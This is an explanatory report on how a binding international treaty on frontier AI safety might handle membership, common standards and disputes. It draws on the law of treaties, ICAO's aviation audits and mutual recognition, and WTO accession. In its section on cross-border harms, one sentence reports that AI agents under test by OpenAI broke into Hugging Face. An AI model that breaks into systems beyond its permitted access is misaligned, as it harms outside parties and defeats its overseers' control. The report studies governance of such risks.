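# Designing binding international agreements on frontier AI safety: membership, common standards and dispute bodies

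## What a binding agreement on frontier AI would have to settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A binding international agreement on frontier AI safety would be a treaty in which governments accept legal duties about how developers under their authority build, test, secure and release such models. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, though governments have begun to propose common rules. Singapore suggested a UN framework convention in September (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

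The drafters of a binding agreement on frontier AI would have to settle who may join and on what terms, who writes the common technical rules and keeps them current, and who decides when members disagree. Drafters faced the same questions in civil aviation, with the Chicago Convention of 1944, and in world trade, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) from 1995, and they settled them quite differently. Comparing their answers requires some terms from treaty law.

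### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four conditions for a binding treaty, whatever the document is called: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the document, and it is in writing. An "accord" or an "exchange of notes" can meet all four. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" because they want no legal duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Whether a document binds matters for AI because governments have already produced many principles, recommendations and summit statements, which an opinion article, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, describes as "vocabulary without obligation".

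The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the rules on treaties; the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the full text in 1980. A state usually begins the process of joining a treaty by signing it. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing only obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A signatory accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, and the interval between the two steps gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification, on terms that the treaty sets or the members negotiate.

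A treaty commonly enters into force once a set number of states have consented to it, and negotiators sometimes require that particular kinds of state be among them. If they set no condition, every negotiating state must consent first. Once the treaty is in force, each consenting state is a party, must perform it in good faith, and may not cite its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision as it applies to itself. Drafters can forbid reservations. Even if they do not, a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When a state makes a reservation, the other parties gain the same release in their dealings with it.

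Neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, has fully accepted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which has 118 parties according to the United Nations' status record. The United States signed in April 1970 but has never ratified, so it is not a party. China acceded in September 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, which provides for judicial settlement, arbitration and conciliation of certain disputes. It thereby declined compulsory adjudication, in which one party can bring another before a dispute body without its consent to that case. The Soviet Union had rejected the same article in 1986. Denmark, in turn, does not regard itself as bound towards any state with such a reservation by the provisions that the excluded procedure was meant to cover. The practical damage is limited because the Convention largely restates customary law, which binds even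 states that never joined.

A state's right to leave a treaty depends on the treaty's exit clause. If there is none, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may withdraw, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. If one party commits a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This remedy is awkward for a safety treaty because, if one state's developers skip the agreed tests, the injured state may respond by releasing its own developers from testing, which leaves everyone with more untested models.

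### Entry, updating and disputes

When drafters leave a design question open, the ordinary law of treaties supplies a default answer, but most of these defaults are poor for frontier AI.

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so membership depends on the terms of entry. The drafters can open the treaty to every state or to a named list, or they can require each applicant to negotiate its entry and prove that its domestic law is adequate to meet the treaty's obligations.

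A treaty is hard to update because, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. After a few rounds of amendment, parties can be bound by different versions, and a state that joins late may be bound by the new text toward some members and the old text toward others. That might be acceptable for a border treaty but would work badly for a testing standard that engineers revise twice a year. Drafters therefore often put detailed rules in a technical annex, which the parties can usually change more easily than the treaty itself, and have a standing joint committee of the parties' representatives maintain it. Another method is the framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer worked this way, and its Montreal Protocol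 followed in 1987. A more demanding arrangement is dynamic alignment, a duty to keep adopting another party's rules as they change.

A court or panel can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, either in advance or for the case at hand. Without a clause providing for this, the parties are left to argue and eventually suspend the treaty. To make such a clause acceptable to states, a treaty usually also needs a security exception, which lets a party depart from its duties to protect essential security interests. The scope of that exception is a serious problem for a technology with obvious military uses, since a broad one could exempt parties from most of the treaty.

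### Strict duties or wide membership

Every added duty gives some state a reason to stay out. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) review 49 proposals for new AI bodies and describe a difficulty for institutions that work by consensus. Very broad ones may be slow and reach only a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement, while narrow ones, especially any that exclude China, risk a fractured and ineffective regime.

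The UN took a broad approach to membership in its work on cyberspace. According to The Indian Express article, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and in 2015 produced eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks deadlocked, two rival processes followed, and both reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021. The permanent body that now continues the work is still non-binding. The article concludes that consensus norms are possible only if the main adversaries take part. One case is weak evidence that their participation is necessary, but it does show that talks with broad membership may produce little in a decade.

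The number of members is also a bad measure of a frontier AI treaty's breadth. The Indian Express article calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, so a treaty with a hundred parties that lacked both would reach few of the models it was written for. A treaty between those two alone would reach most of them and might be strict, but it would give no other country a say. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* makes that complaint about the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. The clause on entry into force may therefore matter more than the clause on who can join. Drafters could provide that the duties begin only when every state that hosts frontier developers has ratified, but each of those states would then hold a veto.

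Drafters can soften the choice by allowing reservations, adding an optional protocol under which willing parties take on more duties than the rest, or starting with a framework convention and tightening it later. None of these removes the difficulty, because a state that accepts only the light duties still acts as a rival even though it is formally a member.

### What a frontier safety rule might require

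Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most begin with a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model falls under special duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a Biden administration executive order set one for reporting at 10²⁶. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of detecting and counting it. But a compute threshold works only as a first filter, and a fixed one becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 6 × 10²⁴ four years later, so an equally capable model would fall below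 the European threshold.

The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on capability evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as attacking computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons. A rule might forbid release, or further training, until the developer has run agreed tests and the results fall within agreed limits. But Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a question can shift a result considerably, that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. High scores are also harder to interpret than low ones. A model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. At least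 as of early 2025, the tests were not reliable enough for a treaty to make their scores decisive.

A binding agreement that requires incident reporting would have to define an incident. Developers would tell their government, and governments would tell one another, when a model causes serious harm or nearly does. The Tribune's comment compares the new US-China channel with the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like; no shared definition exists for AI. European law already has a reporting duty, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about what it covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this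 at least partly to that uncertainty. An equally vague treaty would presumably leave incidents unreported too.

Other proposed duties apply to the developer rather than the model. Developers would have to secure model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the safety filters and retrain the model for other purposes. They would also have to let outside auditors check their tests, security and risk procedures. Some of these checks require access to a model's inner workings, which a government may refuse to give foreigners. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that national safety institutes would need mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. It is unclear how much American and Chinese officials would trust each other's certificates.

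### Why states might want the rules in common

Frontier AI systems can harm people outside the country that licensed them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for users around the world. A country's own strict rules do little to protect its hospitals and banks from models that developers elsewhere have tested badly. The supply chain for AI hardware is also international, so a government acting alone will find it hard to check who is training which models.

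States also fear losing ground to rivals. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported that Guterres warned in September 2026 against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That argument fits better if each state likes mutual caution best and fears only being cautious alone. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments, is then nearly sufficient, because neither state has a reason to defect once it can see the other holding back. If each would still rather run ahead while its rival holds back, the treaty also needs penalties or rewards that make cheating unattractive. Which case applies may differ from rule to rule. A state gives up little by reporting incidents,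 whereas it might gain a great deal by secretly training past a cap.

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, rejected centralised international control of AI. There is a respectable argument for his position while the science is young, because a mistaken common rule does damage in every country it covers and takes longer to repeal than a national one.

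### What other fields can and cannot show

Existing binding law on AI does not include an agreement among the frontier powers on safety rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the EU's AI Act is the legislation of one bloc. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres called existing protections fragmented at the November summit in Barbados and asked states to "begin discussions". Most of the evidence on how such an agreement would work therefore has to come from other fields.

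*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objection to such comparisons is that the two technologies are too different. They do differ, since AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on specific materials, which are unevenly spread around the world. Hatz replies that much of the value of these comparisons does not depend on similarity. They supply concepts for describing rivalry, record what failed and why, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, is a useful failure. The Soviet Union saw it as an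 attempt to make the American lead permanent, and a treaty that froze today's ranking in AI would invite the same suspicion.

Hatz's defence seems right, but it leaves drafters without a forecast, which is what they would most like to have. A precedent can show that states once accepted a procedure and where that procedure broke down, but not that they would accept it for AI. When a regime has worked, the reason may be its text or the commercial interests its members already shared, and nobody can rerun the history of world trade with one clause changed to find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is similarly cautious about domestic policy. It draws lessons about transparency from the history of oil and tobacco companies, but disclaims any suggestion that AI must follow the same course.

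Another reason for care is that an AI inspectorate could take decades to gain the powers it needs, which would be too slow for models that change every few months. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual template for such a body. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took on its leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997, forty years after its founding.

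A precedent is most useful when we can identify the feature that made it work and check whether AI shares it. Aviation agreements can be enforced because an airliner has to land, and the state where it lands can turn it away. Model weights can cross borders without a similar check. Chinese models with downloadable weights already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, as The Indian Express article notes, and a regime that governs only Western developers would not cover them. Training chips are much more like airliners because they are physical, few companies make them, and a government can stop them at the border.

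## Civil aviation since 1944: shared standards, audits and mutual recognition

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention, rests on each government's power to turn foreign aircraft away. It recognises every state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, so foreign airlines need permission to run scheduled services there. States agree on minimum standards for aircraft and crews, and in return they accept each other's certificates. The treaty also founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes the standards. Several AI proposals since 2023 draw on ICAO.

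### Joining the Convention

According to ICAO, 54 states came to the Chicago conference, and 52 of them had signed the treaty by the time the conference closed on 7 December 1944. The treaty needed 26 ratifications and entered into force on 4 April 1947. The negotiators had expected a delay, so they also signed an interim agreement, under which a provisional council met in Montreal from June 1945, nearly two years before the treaty became binding.

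A member of the United Nations, or a state that had stayed neutral in the war, could join ICAO by notifying the US government. Any other state, mainly the defeated powers, needed the UN's approval, a four-fifths vote of the ICAO Assembly and the consent of every country it had attacked. These terms did not concern aviation, so an applicant did not have to show that it had an aviation law or any qualified inspectors. ICAO now has 193 members, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

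The Soviet Union did not attend the Chicago conference and joined the convention only in 1970. The other members could tolerate its absence because Soviet aircraft still needed permission to enter their airspace.

### How ICAO makes a rule

The Convention keeps its technical rules apart from the treaty text. To amend the treaty, the Assembly, where each member has one vote, must approve the change by two thirds. At least two thirds of the members must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do. The technical rules are in annexes that states never ratify. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how ICAO changes them in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on international bodies:

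1. The Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states, refers a safety problem to the Air Navigation Commission. The Commission's 19 members are aviation specialists whom states nominate and the Council appoints.
2. One of the Commission's 17 technical panels studies the problem and may draft a rule. The panel's experts are supposed to give technical advice and not to speak for their governments.
3. The Commission reviews the draft and sends it to states and industry for comment. It then adjusts the text and adds an impact assessment and an implementation plan, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains.
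4. The Council adopts the rule if two thirds of its members, now 24 states, vote for it.
5. States have three months to register disapproval. Unless a majority of all members do so, the rule becomes effective about four months after adoption.
6. The rule starts to apply about four months after that. At least one month before, each state must tell ICAO about any difference between the rule and its own practice.

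Article 90 of the Convention sets out steps 4 and 5, and an ICAO chart gives the exact intervals. According to ICAO, a proposal usually takes about two years to reach adoption, so a rule usually applies more than two and a half years after it is proposed. ICAO has adopted over 12,000 standards and recommended practices this way, in 19 annexes. States are expected to conform to the standards, while following the recommended practices is only desirable.

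Treaties do not usually bind a state that stays silent. Article 90 reverses this default, so 97 governments would have to object within three months to stop a rule. *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide to the procedure, reports that this has never happened. When the Assembly elects the Council, it must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, so the governments that a bad rule would harm most usually have a vote on it.

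A state that dislikes a rule has an easier way out than organising 96 others. Article 37 obliges members only to collaborate towards "the highest practicable degree" of uniformity. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different practice is necessary, may depart from it if it notifies ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, the Convention gives states sixty days to give notice, though ICAO's chart now allows longer. The Council must then tell every other member. States are therefore unconditionally obliged only to report how their own practice differs, except over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

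A state may depart from an international airworthiness standard, but other states may then refuse entry to the aircraft affected. If an aircraft did not meet the standard when it was certified, Article 39 requires its certificate to list every failure. Article 40 then bars the aircraft from international flight except with the permission of each state it enters.

This works only if governments know where they fall short and admit it. In its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers audits from 2022 to 2024, ICAO found that a third of its members struggle to establish thorough procedures for bringing their aviation law into line with the annexes in time. Such a state may unintentionally differ from a standard for years. Article 54 requires the Council to report infractions to the members, and to the Assembly if the offender does nothing, but the Convention gave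 the Council no inspectors. The Council can also hear disputes between states, though it seldom decides one.

### What Article 33 promises

Under the mutual recognition rule in Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a state must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences of the country where an aircraft is registered, if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline that flew to forty countries might face forty inspection regimes.

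After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded the type and barred DC-10s registered abroad, although European authorities had found their own aircraft fit to fly. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), a federal appeals court held that the FAA had breached its duty under Article 33 to recognise foreign certificates. On that reading, a state may refuse a foreign certificate only if it shows that the other country falls below the minimum standards, not merely because it disagrees with the other authority's judgement.

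Until the 1990s nobody systematically collected such evidence, which left a gap in the Convention. A government could copy ICAO's standards into its law, employ no one to enforce them, and still issue certificates that looked the same as any other country's.

### Who checks the regulators

The United States acted first, after an airliner from the Colombian company Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in January 1990. In August 1992 the FAA began assessing the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. It left the oversight of individual airlines to those authorities, and from 1994 it published its findings. A country now receives Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell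 seats on those airlines' flights under a shared flight code.

ICAO followed in the mid-1990s with assessments that a state had to request and that stayed confidential. According to ICAO, its Assembly resolved in 1998 to replace them with regular, mandatory audits. The first began in January 1999 and covered only the annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO extended the audits to all the safety annexes in 2005. In 2013 it moved to continuous monitoring, in which it chooses which states to visit based on risk and can update a state's result between full audits. At a 2006 conference, the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make the results public, and from March 2008 ICAO would name any state that withheld its consent. Today anyone can compare countries in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* viewer.

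In January 2004, an aircraft of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh and killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline on safety grounds, but the French public did not know. European governments learned from the crash that keeping such bans secret was dangerous. The EU's Regulation 2111/2005 created a common public list of banned airlines, and the European Commission issued the first one in March 2006. The Commission can ban a single airline, or every airline certified by a country whose authority it judges incapable of supervising them. Unlike an American downgrade, a listing also stops existing flights.

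ICAO's mandatory audits began seven years after the United States, a large market, had started its own. The American programme probably made ICAO's audits easier to accept, since a government that already expected an FAA inspection had less to lose from a multilateral one.

### What the audit scores measure

ICAO's auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A country's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is

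effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

ICAO does not score a country on aircraft design if it builds no aircraft. All other questions count equally, so a missing training record lowers the overall score as much as a lack of accident investigators. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. The overall score measures how well a government can supervise aviation. ICAO does not audit airlines or airports, and an airline can be much better or worse than its regulator.

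The world average audit score reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. Among the 159 countries with comparable data, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. At the end of 2024, 86 states scored 75% or higher (ICAO, 2025). National scores vary widely. Business Day's *SA ranks eighth globally in world’s safest aviation systems* (2026) gives South Africa a preliminary 95.1%, while Costa Rica got 61.9% in its late 2025 audit, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. Six states, including Somalia and Yemen, had not been audited by the end of 2024. Average scores by subject range from 56.1% for accident investigation to 82.5% for airworthiness.

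ICAO also divides the questions among eight elements of a working oversight system. The world averages, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authority's organisation and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
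| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five rows, which cover what a government has set up, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the last three, which cover how it uses those arrangements, rose by 3.7. Audited governments seem to have been much better at passing regulations and training staff than at making an airline fix a fault. The same pattern would probably appear under an AI treaty whose inspectors mainly asked for laws, offices and written procedures.

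Audit results also go out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records only 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025, and at that rate a typical member would wait nearly ten years between visits. The auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. ICAO is considering a time limit on old results. Costa Rica illustrates the need for one, since its 2017 score of 89.7% stood for eight years until a new audit cut it by almost 28 points.

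ICAO counted only four fatal accidents in about 38 million airline flights in 2025, but it is hard to say how many crashes the audits have prevented. In its audit report, ICAO compares the fall in fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection from earlier accident rates. It acknowledges that better technology and other oversight measures also contributed, so the comparison cannot isolate the audits' effect.

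### How Europe and the United States accept each other's findings

Article 33 covers aircraft that fly in from abroad. It does much less for a manufacturer that wants to sell a new model abroad, because the buyer's country will register the aircraft and issue its certificate. American and European manufacturers regularly sell aircraft across the Atlantic, and repeating every test would be slow and expensive, so the EU and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in June 2008. It entered into force in May 2011. Microsoft's volume quotes the agreement's statement that the two sides' rules and procedures are "sufficiently compatible to permit reciprocal acceptance of approvals and findings of compliance".

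A joint committee called the Bilateral Oversight Board runs the agreement. Its members are officials from the FAA, the European Commission and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), who decide by consensus. The board takes up disagreements that technical staff cannot settle, and it can amend the annexes. Below it, a Certification Oversight Board oversees design approvals and a Joint Maintenance Coordination Board oversees repair stations. The agreement has no court. The European Common Aviation Area goes further, because the EU's neighbours that join it adopt EU aviation law.

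Aviation authorities accept each other's approvals to varying degrees. When an American company designs an aircraft, the FAA does the main certification work, and EASA, as the validating authority, decides how far to rely on it. For some standard parts and minor changes, EASA accepts the American approval as it stands. For many larger changes, it issues its own certificate based on the FAA's findings, without a technical review. For a new type of aircraft, it examines selected points, usually where the two rulebooks differ or the design is novel. EASA may still refuse approval. The same procedure applies in reverse to European designs.

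The two sides required evidence of competence from the start. The maintenance annex, for example, lists the European countries whose authorities may inspect repair stations on the FAA's behalf, and a country joins the list only after an assessment. Each side then samples the other's work, observes its inspections and shares the results of quality audits. If one side loses confidence in the other, the two must consult, and the side with doubts can then stop accepting some or all of the other's findings. These terms are far more demanding than the Chicago Convention's entry terms, and they cover only two parties, both with large, experienced regulators. National AI safety institutes that hoped to accept each other's model tests would need something closer to this bilateral arrangement than to Article 33.

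### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA and other authorities validated its decision. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which most pilots did not know about. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Other countries would usually have waited for the FAA, which knew the design best, to act. But China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA did so on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for such an order. The FAA followed on 13 March. EASA had also barred foreign airlines from flying the type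 into Europe, and no government seemed eager to contest the ban. It was open to challenge if the American court's reading of Article 33 is right, though Article 9 of the Convention, which allows emergency restrictions on flights for public safety, might have justified it.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, explained in October 2019 how the FAA came to approve the design. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. As Boeing changed MCAS during development, its submissions never described the software as one complete system, and the FAA's staff did not understand it well enough to judge it. EASA had therefore relied on the findings of the FAA, which was itself relying on Boeing. Spot checks by the validating authority offer little protection against this, because they focus on features that somebody has already flagged as new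 or unusual. AI developers also run most of the tests on their own models, so a foreign government that accepted a national certificate might be indirectly relying on the developer's description of its product.

The grounding ended country by country. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft on 18 November 2020. EASA had refused to leave approval of the changes to the FAA, so it carried out its own review and test flights before lifting its ban on 27 January 2021. China's regulator accepted the design changes in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the type again until January 2023. For about two years after the second crash, then, FAA approval of this aircraft was no longer enough for regulators abroad.

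The agreement between the EU and the United States survived. EASA stopped relying on American findings for one design but kept accepting them for thousands of other products. It could do this because the agreement had always let each side re-examine the other's findings. Without that right, EASA would have had to either let an aircraft it distrusted fly or break the agreement.

The FAA and EASA now want to rely on each other more. At a conference in Virginia on 18 June 2026, they made ten commitments, including exchanging more information on safety oversight, sharing operational data for rulemaking, streamlining approvals of advanced technology and speeding up the safe introduction of automated systems on the flight deck (EASA, 2026). Their leaders are to meet regularly to review progress. The pledge sets no deadlines and does not amend the agreement. The promise to approve automated systems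 faster also raises an old question about oversight, since the MAX disaster began with automated flight software that no regulator had fully examined.

### Publicity or access to markets

In her chapter of the Microsoft volume, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that ICAO's system works partly through reputation and partly because the United States and the EU impose some penalties themselves. The evidence favours her account over the common view that ICAO, which cannot punish anyone, works only by publishing results and prompting governments to improve out of pride.

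The clearest case is Mexico, which the FAA downgraded to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add services to the United States, their largest foreign market, until the FAA restored the top rating in September 2023. FAA experts helped the Mexican authority correct its failings, so pressure was not the only cause of the recovery, but Mexico had a strong commercial reason to accept the help. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019 without any warning sign in the country's public ICAO score, which still stood at 89.7%. It restored the rating in early 2021, after Costa Rica had fixed the deficiencies.

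Thailand's case shows the two mechanisms working together. In 2015, ICAO auditors reported serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai authority had to re-examine its airlines one by one. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. Other governments needed the published finding to know where to look, but it became expensive for Thailand only when they acted on it.

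Some evidence suggests that exclusion from rich markets is not the only reason countries improve their aviation safety. Nigeria raised its score from 70% in 2023 to 91.4% in April 2026, subject to final validation, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria improves in aviation safety rating to 91.4% after ICAO audit* (2026). It traced the causes of its failures and carried out a plan that ICAO checked, apparently without the pressure of a new foreign ban. The regional averages are even harder to explain by market access. Between 2014 and 2024, western and central Africa rose from 39% to 58% on licensing and certification, while the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, where the American market matters most, fell from 73% to 69%. However, a low starting point and outside aid may explain part of the African gain, and the FAA does not rate countries whose airlines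 have no business in the United States.

Officials do not separate concern for reputation from concern for routes. Business Day describes a high ICAO score as a prerequisite for lasting access to markets, so even a government that seems to care only about its reputation may be thinking about routes. Audits and technical help probably produced much of the slow, general improvement, while the threat of exclusion probably produced the quick corrections in countries with something to lose. The Chicago Convention also includes penalties rather than relying on publicity alone. Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and Article 88 takes away a defaulting state's votes.

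The need for market access also constrained the United States, the strongest country in the system. No other country could downgrade it with much effect, but Boeing could not deliver the MAX to European or Chinese airlines until their regulators were satisfied. Foreign regulators would have the same leverage over a frontier AI developer that earned much of its revenue abroad, but not over one that gave its model weights away.

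ICAO has had more trouble where its members want different things. The EU grew impatient with talks on aircraft emissions and moved to charge foreign airlines under its own emissions trading scheme. ICAO's compromise was a carbon-offsetting system with a voluntary phase through 2026. China and Russia declined to join that phase, arguing that the targets would penalise developing countries. Safety is easier to agree on because every government's citizens fly on other countries' aircraft, and a crash is bad for the airline that caused it. In this respect, AI incident reporting looks more like aviation safety, while a cap on training looks more like the emissions dispute.

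## World trade since 1995: negotiated entry, international standards and compulsory rulings

The WTO began work in January 1995 and differs from ICAO on most points of design. Applicants must negotiate their entry. The organisation writes hardly any technical standards and relies on those of outside bodies. A WTO member that departs from an international standard may have to defend its rule before a panel, while a state that departs from an ICAO standard need only notify the others.

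### Joining the WTO

Article XII of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty, lets a government join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO" but does not list those terms. The applicant can be a state or a customs territory that runs its own trade policy, so Taiwan could join in 2002 even though most members do not recognise it as a state.

When a government applies to join the WTO, the members set up a working party open to any of them. The applicant submits a memorandum on its trade laws and answers written questions about it. According to FES Geneva (2009), the Geneva office of a German political foundation, two sets of talks follow. The working party examines whether the applicant's laws comply with WTO rules. Meanwhile, each interested member bargains separately with the applicant over tariffs and access to its services markets. The applicant must give all members whatever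 it concedes to one, so small members benefit from concessions won by the United States or the EU.

The working party collects the results in a report, schedules of commitments and a draft protocol of accession. Article XII requires a two-thirds vote for approval, and membership begins 30 days after the applicant accepts the terms, according to the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy there. In practice, members decide by consensus instead of voting, and the process has no fixed schedule, according to the guide *WTO Accessions*.

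Under the consensus rule, a single member can hold up an applicant for reasons unrelated to trade law. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, blocked Russia's membership until the two countries agreed in November 2011 on how to monitor trade across their disputed border. Russia's accession took 19 years and 2 months, the longest listed in Wikipedia's *Member states of the World Trade Organization*. China's took 15 years and 5 months, and the shortest, Kyrgyzstan's, took 2 years and 10 months.

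Accession talks can also stop for years. Ethiopia's resumed in 2020 after a break of eight years, and Uzbekistan's after fifteen, according to the WTO (2021). Ethiopia applied in 2003 and committed to finishing by 2026, as ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia's Progress in Accession Talks* reports. Comoros and Timor-Leste completed their talks in early 2024 and were set to become the first new members since 2016 (WTTL's *Two New WTO Members Welcomed*). That August, 22 governments were still negotiating, according to a WTO release in Capital Ethiopia.

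Long entry talks do benefit the existing members, because an applicant will change its laws to get in and the members lose much of that leverage once it joins. China reviewed some 2,300 national laws and regulations around its entry, by its government's count, and accepted duties that no founding member had, including a yearly review of its compliance for most of its first decade. But a frontier AI agreement could not use this procedure unchanged. China's accession took longer than large language models have existed, and during such talks the applicant's developers would be under no common rules.

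### Clubs with a fixed rulebook

Some newer trade agreements admit applicants mainly on their ability to meet existing rules. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in force since December 2018, has twelve members around the Pacific and in Europe. Its text does not change when a country joins, according to *CPTPP accession* by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Under the two benchmarks in the CPTPP Commission's *Accession Process of the CPTPP* (2019), an applicant must show how it will comply with all the existing rules and must make market access offers of what the members later called "the highest standard".

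The United Kingdom was the first country to go through this. CPTPP's *Report of the Accession Working Group for the United Kingdom* (2023) records each stage:

- **February 2021:** the UK applied, and in June the members agreed to start.
- **September 2021:** the working group met and created 23 expert groups, which went through the agreement chapter by chapter and asked how British law complied.
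- **February 2022:** the group accepted that the UK could meet most of the obligations and invited its market access offers.
- **March 2023:** the two sides substantially concluded the talks.
- **July 2023:** the group agreed the terms, and the parties signed the accession protocol two days later.

The procedure allows an applicant 30 days from the working group's first meeting to submit its offers. The group avoided this deadline by keeping its "first meeting" open from September to February, which gave the experts time to check British law before offers were due. The check prompted the UK to introduce advance rulings on customs valuation in April 2023, because one chapter requires customs authorities to give importers such rulings. The protocol also makes small exceptions to the otherwise fixed rulebook through special clauses for Northern Ireland.

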